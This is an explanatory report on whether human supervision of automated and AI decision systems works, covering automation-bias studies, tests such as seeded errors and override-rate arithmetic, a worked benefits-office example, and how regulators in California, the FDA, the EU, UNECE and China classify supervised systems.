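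Whether people and AI did better together than alone depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI seem to have known when to trust it, while people who were worse overruled it at the wrong times. People and AI together also did better at creating content than at making decisions, and most exemption clauses concern decisions.

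Later medical research found similar results. Medical Economics reports that, in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, doctors using AI did not outperform AI alone, or whichever of the doctor and the AI did better separately. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, summarized in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI helped doctors whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the teams did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

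These averages are weaker evidence against supervision than they seem. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare disastrous errors, which barely affect the average. Also, in most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, people took advice from AI rather than approving or stopping its actions. Still, as AI overtakes people at more tasks, regulators have less reason to assume that adding a person improves decisions.

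### What helps a supervisor

Expertise and a personal stake in the result both seem to help people supervise automated systems. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. Five of the nine studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the task, who earn more by finishing quickly. A reviewer with a quota of three hundred loan refusals an hour has a similar incentive to rush.

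Supervisors must also be able to check the software's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Design can help keep people involved. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching off the automation were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. Their behavior on the road may differ from their answers.

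Explaining a system's output to the people supervising it has helped less than hoped. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who were shown which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model still lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, and their small improvement over clinicians without explanations could have been due to chance. This is a problem for rules such as the FDA's review criterion, which relies on showing doctors the basis of a recommendation. Reading the underlying studies may work better than looking at a highlighted X-ray.

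Training has not solved the problem either. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and faulty advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. The AI Act's literacy duty is unlikely to achieve more than the course did.

Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions they were looking for.

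Making people think before they see or accept an AI's answer is more promising than giving them explanations. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 online participants an AI adviser for choosing healthier ingredients. Some had to answer before seeing its advice, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though they did not eliminate it. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which gives software companies a reason to leave them out.

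## Tests of whether oversight is real

Experiments on doctors and drivers show that supervision often fails, but not whether it fails in a particular clinic or benefits office. Most controlled studies also use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. Finding out whether a firm's oversight is effective therefore requires testing it at that firm. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green's review of 41 policies, found that the policies reject rubber-stamping without setting a standard for telling whether oversight is meaningful.

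### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective only under four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the supervisor can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a form for objections that nobody reads.
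- *Epistemic access*: the supervisor knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control*: the supervisor can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars through a long, uneventful shift may be unable to concentrate.
- *Fitting intentions*: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

Employers can undermine the last condition without intending harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the software. Many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume, according to EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Article 14(4) of the AI Act does not cover this problem, because the abilities it lists concern what supervisors can do and understand, not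 what their employer rewards.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A test should match what the law expects of the person. A driver who only has to take over needs a different test from a doctor who is supposed to improve on the software's diagnosis.

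### What the design allows

Before testing a reviewer, an inspector can check whether the system's design lets the reviewer affect the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues use this influence to formally define their three reviewer roles. They model the system as an *oracle machine*, a theoretical computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question (here, the source is the reviewer) and continue with the answer. A question is a *real query* if the reviewer's answer can lead to more than one final output, not counting the option of stopping the machine.

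The number of real queries then determines the type of arrangement:

| Role | Real queries | Example: a route planner | Term in computability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or ignores one route | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | The driver picks from several routes | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | The driver and the planner discuss the trip and may settle on a train | Turing reduction |

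The power to stop a machine can matter more than the word "trivial" suggests. A caseworker who can only approve or block a refusal of benefits is a trivial monitor under this definition, but blocking a wrong refusal may keep someone in their home.

The scheme's greater weakness is that it describes what the reviewer could change, which a firm can fake. The firm could ask the reviewer a question that the software can already answer, such as "What is 1+1?", or ask for a judgment and then ignore it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that showing a human is in the loop is much easier than showing how much the human contributes. They also argue that a lender whose staff looked only at a credit score, as in the SCHUFA case, had turned an apparent endpoint action into trivial monitoring. An inspector could not have learned that from the software's design.

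### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test whether human oversight works. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that staff have heard about automation bias. Checklists are cheap, but a firm can satisfy every item while its reviewers miss most errors. The second is an experiment, in which researchers watch reviewers at work and measure whether they catch errors and correct them properly. Experiments give direct evidence, but they take money and expertise, and the results may not apply to other workplaces.

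Langer and colleagues warn that, without clear standards, small businesses may avoid AI because they don't know whether they comply. They also warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant if a firm can justify it afterward.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a firm with excellent paperwork and careless reviewers would clearly pass the checklist and never face the experiment. It would be safer to use the checklist only to fail firms. A firm whose system has no working stop button, for example, could fail without an experiment, because the supervisor cannot stop the system.

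A good checklist can call for experiments. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes questions about whether institutions inject anomalies to see how staff respond and whether they test staff without the system's help. It also covers simpler matters, such as a maximum workload per shift and whether staff can halt the whole system without reprisal.

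### Why the override rate proves little

EDPS also recommends tracking the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It depends on three quantities:

- *q*, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

If the reviewer always replaces a wrong output with the right one, then

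override rate = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*

remaining error = *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Three very different reviewers can have an override rate of 1%:

| Reviewer | *q* | *d* | *f* | Override rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with good software | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Careless, with bad software | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Overrides one case in 100 at random | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20.6% |

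A regulator who sees only the 1% cannot tell them apart, and the same is true of higher rates. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Without knowing how often VioGén was wrong, nobody can say whether the officers should have disagreed more often.

The override rate becomes useful once someone has independently measured how often the system is wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If an audit finds that 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most one error in 20.

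The formulas also show that a diligent reviewer can make a good system worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if *qd* exceeds (1 − *q*)*f*. Suppose software gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors but overrides 1% of its correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 90 errors and introduces 99. The review may still be worthwhile if the 90 errors were much more serious than the 99, but the problem would go unnoticed under a law that requires only diligence.

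A firm can easily produce a respectable override rate by giving reviewers a quota of changes. The tests below are harder to fake, though a firm could try to game each one.

### Authority, time and information

To test a reviewer's authority, an inspector can override a few dummy cases and follow each to its final outcome. The oversight fails the test if an override has no effect, if it takes much more effort than an approval, or if staff who override more often get worse ratings for it. In the Polish job centers where clerks almost never changed the algorithm's choice, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the EDPS, although the clerks had formal authority to make them. A firm could ban penalties for overrides and still pay bonuses for cases closed per hour, so the inspector also needs to read the bonus scheme.

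Even good record-keeping can discourage overrides. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organizations to log each override and the reasons for it. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can justify their objection. A firm could make the burden more equal by also asking reviewers to give a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

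The time test compares the minutes available for each case with the minutes needed. The time available is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of cases. The time needed is how long competent people take per case when they work carefully through a sample of closed cases. A firm fails if the time available is less than the time needed, however conscientious its staff are. Computer logs can also show how long reviewers spend on each case, which at Cigna was about a second. A firm could inflate the logged time by leaving files open in the background, or reduce the time needed by choosing easy cases, so an outsider should choose the sample.

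A reviewer also needs facts that do not come from the system. To test this, an inspector can give experts the reviewer's usual screen, plenty of time and a set of cases with known errors. The arrangement fails if the experts cannot find many of the errors, because no reviewer can be expected to catch those errors from the same screen. For example, a loan officer who sees only a credit score cannot tell that the agency has confused two people with the same name. A firm could try to pass this test by adding a summary written by the same software, which may repeat the software's mistake, or by attaching a 500-page file that nobody has time to read.

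### Seeded errors

A seeded error, a known wrong output placed among real cases, tests most of these conditions at once. A reviewer who catches it must have had enough information, time and attention, and must have been willing to act.

Airports have used the method for years. Because real weapons are rare, many add prerecorded X-ray images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

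The number of seeded errors determines how much the test can prove. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of catching *n* seeded errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a reviewer who misses 5%, the chance of catching 59 in a row is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

That is just below 5%, while the chance of catching 58 in a row is just above it. If a reviewer catches all 59, an inspector can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A reviewer who misses one has not necessarily failed, but needs a longer test, with at most one miss in 93, to support the same conclusion. Other targets need different numbers:

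| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded errors needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

Showing that a reviewer is bad takes far fewer seeded errors than showing that one is good. A reviewer who truly misses 5% of errors would miss three or more out of five seeded errors less than once in 800 tests, so an inspector who sees that result can stop testing.

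The test also has to include outputs that are known to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

All these calculations assume that the seeded errors resemble the system's real ones. A firm could rig the test by planting absurd errors, such as a claimant born in 1812, or by telling staff which day it will take place. Honest firms can also have trouble making realistic errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the weapon images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. The best source of test errors is probably the system's own past mistakes, though a firm can use only the ones somebody noticed.

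Reviewers may also check some outcomes more carefully than others. In its findings on automated recruitment, the ICO describes hiring processes in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects low-scoring candidates with a click. Such a manager could score very well on a test that used only wrongly accepted candidates. Inspectors should therefore plant both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances among the test cases, and report the results separately.

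### Comparing decisions with and without the system

A reviewer who misses a seeded error may have followed the system's bad advice, or may have been unable to decide the case properly even without it. To find out which, an inspector can have reviewers decide closed cases with known answers, showing them the system's output first for only a random subset. If reviewers do well alone but badly after seeing a wrong output, the output is misleading them. If they do badly either way, they need more skill or better information.

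When the law assumes that human reviewers improve on the software, an arrangement fails the test if reviewers who see the software's output are no more accurate than the software alone. The test sample needs to include many cases the software gets wrong, because a firm could otherwise hide the influence of bad advice by choosing cases in which the software is nearly always right.

A firm can collect similar evidence during ordinary work by having reviewers record their own decisions before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks to detect automation bias. But a reviewer in a hurry may enter "approve" every time and wait for the software's answer.

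### Removing the reviewer

Another test is to work out what would have happened without the reviewer. Nobody has to send unreviewed decisions to real people, because a firm can compare the system's logged outputs with the final decisions. The benefit of review is the system's error rate minus the remaining error:

*q* − [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*f*] = *qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*

Human review reduces errors only if the final decisions contain fewer errors than the system's recommendations. If the system made no mistakes in the sample, identical outcomes don't show whether reviewers would catch one. An independent expert therefore has to decide a random selection of the cases from scratch to identify the errors in both.

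Comparing final outcomes also exposes a firm that logs its reviewers' overrides and then ignores them. The firm might respond by having reviewers make trivial changes, such as rewording a letter, so the inspector should count only changes that matter to the person affected.

The comparison can underestimate a good reviewer's contribution. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and have the system redesigned or retrained. If a reviewer reports a recurring fault and the developer fixes it, the system's error rate falls, and the reviewer seems to contribute less.

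### Attention and takeover tests for drivers

An attention test for a driver supervising a Level 2 car measures how much of the time the driver watches the road and how long each look away lasts. A takeover test measures whether the driver can avoid a hazard that the car misses. The driver fails if they take longer to brake or steer after the hazard becomes visible than the time available to avoid a crash.

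A test of whether a human has time to intervene must measure from when the hazard appears rather than from the system's warning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues, citing the federal investigation, report that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. Uber was relying on its driver to watch the road without being prompted, but the driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

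The car had also been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the driver with nothing to do. A company could get flattering results by testing professional drivers in short, busy sessions, so the test should use ordinary owners who have had the car for several weeks and have just been through a long, dull stretch of driving. On the attention test, a carmaker could count a brief glance at the road as full attention, as Ford's BlueCruise did before the San Antonio crash. A better test would measure the total time spent looking away over a longer period, such as Euro NCAP's 30 seconds.

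These tests belong in a simulator or on a closed track, because nobody can safely plant a hazard on a public road.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to award or refuse each claim. A caseworker must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the office has a human in the loop. Four caseworkers handle 6,000 claims a month, and each spends 120 hours a month on them.

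The office would do well on an oversight checklist because its caseworkers have taken a course on automation bias, have written authority to disagree with the software, and log every override. They override 1.2% of recommendations, or 72 a month, which the manager takes as a sign that the software is good.

The other tests give a different picture. The office sets its standards for failure in advance:

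| Test | Result | Standard for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An override needs a 15-minute form, an approval one click | Overriding takes much more effort |
| Time | 4.8 minutes available, 12 needed | Less time available than needed |
| Information | Experts using the caseworkers' screen find 24 of 60 known errors | Experts miss more than 5% |
| Seeded errors | Caseworkers catch 6 of 60 | Caseworkers miss more than 5% |
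| With and without the recommendation | With a wrong recommendation on screen, 50 of 100 decisions are right; when caseworkers decide first, 80 of 100 are | Seeing the recommendation costs more than 5 points |
| Removal of the reviewer | Errors fall from 10% to 9.2% | Review removes less than half of the errors |

The office fails all six. With only 60 seeded errors, the true detection rate could be from about 4% to 21%, but even 21% would be far too low. The caseworkers caught five of the 30 wrong awards and one of the 30 wrong refusals. That difference could be due to chance, so the office would need more seeded errors to know whether caseworkers check less carefully for errors that hurt claimants than for errors that waste money.

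For the removal test, experts decide 400 randomly chosen claims from scratch and find that the software was wrong in 40, so *q* is about 10%, which implies 600 wrong recommendations a month. The experts also check the 72 overrides and find that 60 were right and 12 were wrong. The caseworkers therefore correct 60 of 600 errors, which agrees with the seeded test, and wrongly override 12 of 5,400 correct recommendations. After review, 552 decisions are wrong, or 9.2%.

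The four caseworkers thus prevent a net 48 errors a month. At €40 an hour, their work costs €19,200, or €400 for each error prevented.

The comparison with and without the recommendation suggests a remedy. For that test, caseworkers had 12 minutes per claim and the claimant's full file. The extra time and information probably explain much of the rise in detection from 10% to 50%, and deciding before seeing the recommendation explains the further rise to 80%. Caseworkers who decided first also wrongly overrode 2% of correct recommendations. If they did as well in daily work, the remaining error would be

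0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 3.8%

The office would then make 228 wrong decisions a month instead of 552. It would need ten caseworkers, at €48,000 a month, but each error prevented would cost only about €130.

If the office could not afford ten reviewers, its existing four could properly review a random 40% of claims and leave the rest to the software. They would prevent about 149 errors a month, three times as many as they do now. But 3,600 people a month would then get a decision that no human had approved, and the office could lose any legal advantage that depends on having a human in the loop.

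### Before sale and during use

A software provider can run several of these tests before selling its product. It can check that the override button works, measure how long each case takes to review, and see whether experts can find errors from the reviewer's screen. It can also recruit typical users for trials with seeded errors, comparisons with and without the system's output, and takeover tests.

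Other results depend on the workplace. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that automation bias arises partly from a system's design, which the provider controls, and partly from motivation and organization, which the deployer controls. Only data from actual use can show how many minutes a caseworker has for each case, whether managers punish overrides, and whether people still pay attention after a year. The removal test also needs real cases, because one office's mix of claims may produce more errors than the mix in the provider's trial.

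A good result before sale is therefore close to a best case. The provider could make the result more useful by stating the conditions under which its testers succeeded, such as at least 12 minutes per claim with the full file open. An inspector could then compare those conditions with an employer's staffing records and see, without a new experiment, that 4.8 minutes is too few.

Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. Obvious occasions include a software update, since the new version may make mistakes that reviewers have never seen, and a large change of staff.

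### Limits of the tests

People usually work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. In the benefits office, this may account for part of the caseworkers' better performance in the comparison. Seeded errors reduce the problem if staff know that they exist but not which cases contain them. If a firm seeds errors permanently, the extra vigilance becomes a benefit, which is partly why the EDPS recommends simulated anomalies.

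A short test can still overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If software gets 1% of 6,000 claims wrong, adding 60 seeded errors roughly doubles the number of errors for reviewers to find. People notice common errors more readily than rare ones, so detection may fall again once the test ends.

Seeded errors can also hurt people. If a caseworker approves a false refusal for a real claimant, that person could lose their income, so the office should use invented claimants or have a second system intercept every seeded case. The EDPS checklist calls for injected anomalies only where they do not affect individuals or worsen the operators' performance. In an emergency ward, even an invented patient could distract a doctor from a real one, so a simulation is better. Firms should also be careful about disciplining reviewers for missed errors, because reviewers who lose pay for a miss but not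 for a false override will start rejecting correct outputs.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Experts can usually establish whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, but they may disagree about who is the best applicant for a job. Langer and colleagues add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An inspector can still test clear cases, for example by planting two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and checking whether the reviewer questions a difference in their scores. But only someone who examines the overall pattern could find a slight bias across thousands of applications, because it would not be visible in any single case.

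Small deployers have the most difficulty collecting enough data. A clinic that uses a system for 40 patients a month and plants one seeded error for every 20 real cases would need almost two and a half years to reach 59 seeded errors. If it has three doctors, the combined result would be an average that could hide one who approves everything. Clinics that use the same software could pool their results, but only if their doctors work under similar conditions. A small clinic can still check in a few days whether its doctors have the authority, time and information they need, and a handful of simulated cases would be enough to identify a doctor who misses most errors.

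## Who checks the label, and how the rules could be rewritten

None of the main exemption clauses requires a firm to test its human supervision before claiming the lighter category. The firm chooses the label, and an authority may or may not examine it later.

### The regimes compared

The table covers the rules for driving in California, clinical decision support in the United States, the EU AI Act's filter for listed systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the best-known rule on "solely automated" decisions.

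| | California driving | FDA decision support | EU AI Act filter | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the category | Carmaker | Software company | Provider | Organization making the decision |
| What the human must be able to do | Watch the road and react throughout | Review the basis of a recommendation | Usually nothing specific; one condition calls for proper review | Consider the relevant data and change the decision |
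| Intent or actual use | Intent | Intent | Intent | Actual use |
| Evidence the firm files | None for Level 2, except federal reports of serious crashes | None | A register entry; the full assessment on request | None routinely; its impact assessment on request |
| Who can reclassify | DMV | FDA | National authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | Data protection authority or court |
| Cost of a false label | Cars can lose their registration | The FDA can act against an unauthorized device | Order to comply; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; damages |

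California has rejected a company's label at least once. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without permits. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because they needed a person to monitor them. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tesla later made a similar argument with more success. Uber's cars were openly prototypes, so the DMV did not have to work out what the finished product was meant to be.

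Article 22 is the only one of the four that depends on actual use, and it also gives the affected person the clearest way to challenge the label, as Uber's drivers did in Amsterdam. A patient has no comparable right to have a hospital's software reclassified.

### What the human is for, or what the system does

The table omits the most important difference, which is what determines the category. In California and at the FDA, the category depends largely on the human's intended role, such as a driver watching the road or a doctor reviewing the advice. Under the EU filter, it depends on how the system affects the decision, so software that files job applications can be exempt while software that ranks them is not.

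A rule about the human's role can influence a product's design from the start. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of Sepsis Watch, a warning system from Duke University. Its developers worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. Responsible developers should consult regulators, but the consultation also shows that developers know the human's role can affect which rules apply to their product.

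A rule about what the software does is usually easier to enforce than one about what the human does, because an inspector can run the software but would have to study every workplace that uses it to find out what people do. The rule loses this advantage if it depends on how much weight people give the output, as in New York City, where employers choose the weights themselves. The EU filter mostly avoids this problem because a score or ranking normally fails it, however much or little weight a recruiter gives the output.

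Article 22's wording concerns whether a human took part in the decision, but in the SCHUFA case the EU Court of Justice moved toward considering how strongly lenders relied on the score.

### Leaving the human out of the test

The most direct reform would be to classify systems only by what they do or how much harm a mistake could cause. A car that drives itself across a city would need a permit whether or not someone had to watch the road. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act classified its listed uses this way, before lawmakers added the filter.

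Under a test based only on consequences, a company would gain nothing from adding a confirmation button, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a reviewer was paying attention. But the company would also gain nothing from having a good reviewer, and the test would cover some harmless products. Because bad advice about a drug can kill, a program that warns doctors about giving beta blockers to patients with asthma might need the same review as software that prescribes by itself.

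This reform best suits high-volume decisions about people, because the reviewers often have little time and add little. It is less suited to cases where the human still does most of the work, as when a radiologist has just studied the image that a program summarizes.

### UN Regulation 171

Regulators can also accept that a person supervises a system and regulate the supervision. *UN Regulation No 171*, in force since September 2024, does this for "driver control assistance systems", which it equates with SAE Level 2. It comes from UNECE, a UN commission whose vehicle rules many countries apply, though the United States does not.

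Under the regulation, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for the system. The authority audits the maker's documents, and the car must pass tests on a track and on public roads. The maker must then monitor how the system performs in customers' hands. The regulation also bars the maker from misleading customers about the system's abilities or level of automation, so an authority can raise misleading claims before the car goes on sale. By contrast, the decision in California's case over Tesla's advertising came more than four years after the first advertisements.

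The system has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must respond to a driver who keeps looking away by these deadlines:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warning to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Stronger warning, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control |
| 18 seconds | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

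These limits are generous, since a car at 130 km/h covers about 180 meters before the first deadline and 650 meters before the last. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

A glance back at the road counts if it lasts at least a fifth of a second, so the 0.4-second glances before the San Antonio crash might have counted. But manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away briefly. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. It also warns that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less.

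Under this approach, a carmaker that calls its system Level 2 still needs approval, so the label exempts it from less than it would in California. EU governments may vote on Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 15 December 2026, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group. Californians have been using versions of FSD on city streets since 2020 without such a vote.

The supervised category could keep expanding. UNECE's member countries adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the new rules let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the changes could bring driver assistance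 "too close" to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. That worry seems justified, because each new feature leaves the driver with less to do and makes inattention more likely.

### China's standard for driver assistance

China has also decided to regulate Level 2 directly. Its mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). In the first half of 2026, about 70% of new passenger cars in China had such systems, and more than 30% had a version that follows a navigation route. A rule covering only Level 3 and above would have missed most of the automation on Chinese roads.

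The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, those that handle several lanes and those that follow a route, while the SAE levels don't distinguish between these within Level 2. It also covers data recording, instructions and user training. The *People's Daily* report *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布* (许, 2026) adds that assessment includes track tests, road tests and document checks.

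The April 2026 draft, which may differ from the final text, required systems to continuously detect when drivers took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. Newly submitted models would have 13 months after the standard took effect to meet every requirement, and already approved models would have 25. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reported that drivers who exceeded a set number of lapses would temporarily lose the use of the system.

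MLex describes the new requirements as stricter than international rules. A separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 is due to take effect in China in July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Chinese carmakers will still choose a level, but they will have to meet a safety standard either way.

Such rules would be harder to write for offices. A camera in a car can track the driver's eyes, and almost everyone agrees that the driver should look at the road. Software can record how long a loan officer keeps a file open, but not whether the officer thinks about it.

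### The human and the machine as one system

Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, want regulators to treat the human and the machine as a single system. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to supply a human ability the algorithm lacks and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems, such as confusing displays and badly timed handovers of control.

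The first step they recommend is to state what the person is for. They describe nine possible roles, including correcting errors, explaining decisions, treating people with dignity, slowing a process down and absorbing liability. Different roles need different powers. Someone correcting errors must be able to change the result, but someone explaining decisions only needs to understand them.

Regulators should then consider the setting and write rules for the technology, the person's training and the organization around them. Crootof and colleagues find three models in American law:

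- **Railways.** Designers of systems that automatically stop trains must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give enough warning before the operator has to act, and show what the automation is doing and why. The rules even limit displays to seven colors. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience.
- **Nuclear plants.** In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an instrument wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed. Certain applicants for construction permits must now show that their control room reflects up-to-date research on how people use machines. The details are in 563 pages of guidelines, which are easier to update than a regulation.
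- **Medical devices.** Makers of some moderate-risk devices, such as aids for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, must test whether the intended users can use them effectively. The FDA's guidance leaves the design of the display largely to the maker, because users and settings vary so much.

The third of these models does not apply to non-device decision support. A company therefore has to test whether people can use certain resuscitation aids, but does not have to test whether doctors can spot a mistake in exempt software.

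The railway rule on written assumptions may be the most useful one to copy. Under a similar rule, a company claiming an exemption would have to predict the human's performance in numbers, for instance that doctors will spend two minutes on each recommendation and reject nine in ten wrong ones. An inspector could later compare those predictions with a hospital's records.

Crootof and colleagues accept that this kind of regulation is expensive and will not always be worth it. Their three models come from fields where mistakes kill people and expert agencies already exist. Those fields also have fairly simple goals, whereas people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. They criticized the 2021 draft of the AI Act for leaving nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers to give overseers training and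 authority, but it still divides responsibility between provider and deployer.

### Making the firm prove its oversight

Legislators could keep the exemptions but put the burden of proof on the firm. Software would start in the stricter category and leave it only if the firm showed that typical users catch the software's errors. The Amsterdam court did something similar when it expected Uber to prove that its reviews were meaningful, but only years after the drivers lost their accounts.

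This reform would reward real supervision instead of ignoring it. Reviewers' time on a test need not cost much. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 59 seeded errors needs about ten hours, which comes to about €400 at €40 an hour. Preparing realistic errors and paying independent experts would cost more, but a provider could do much of that once for all its customers.

The main weakness is that supervision may get worse after the trial, so the exemption should lapse for customers who do not meet the trial's conditions. Authorities would also need staff who could recognize a rigged trial, and many are already short of staff.

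Crootof and colleagues suggest a milder version. A company that gave a well-defended account of the human's role could earn lighter scrutiny, while one that refused to give an account, or gave an inaccurate one, could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith. An account is easier to produce than a test, but a firm can defend a role well on paper and still give the person only ten seconds per case. Lighter scrutiny would be safer if it depended on test results.

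### Registration and data from use

A cheaper reform would require every firm that claims an exemption to say so publicly. The EU already requires this for the AI Act's filter, but no equivalent rule covers Level 2 cars in California, exempt clinical software, or hiring tools in New York City.

Registration alone identifies who makes a claim but does not verify it. Firms could also report a few figures from actual use, such as minutes per case for office software and takeovers per thousand miles for supervised ride services. For clinical software, reports of serious injuries would probably help most, though Congress would have to require them.

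Firms will try to improve whatever figure they have to report. A ride company that must report takeovers, for example, could tell drivers to avoid them, which would be dangerous. Detailed logs also let employers monitor their staff closely. It would be better to require a few figures and have outsiders re-decide a small random sample of cases than to collect everything without reading it.

### Liability despite the human

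Lawmakers could also make the firm pay for its system's mistakes, even if a person approved them. Tschider proposes a law that would move liability from humans in the loop to the "humans outside the loop", the people who design, train and test the system and know its faults best.

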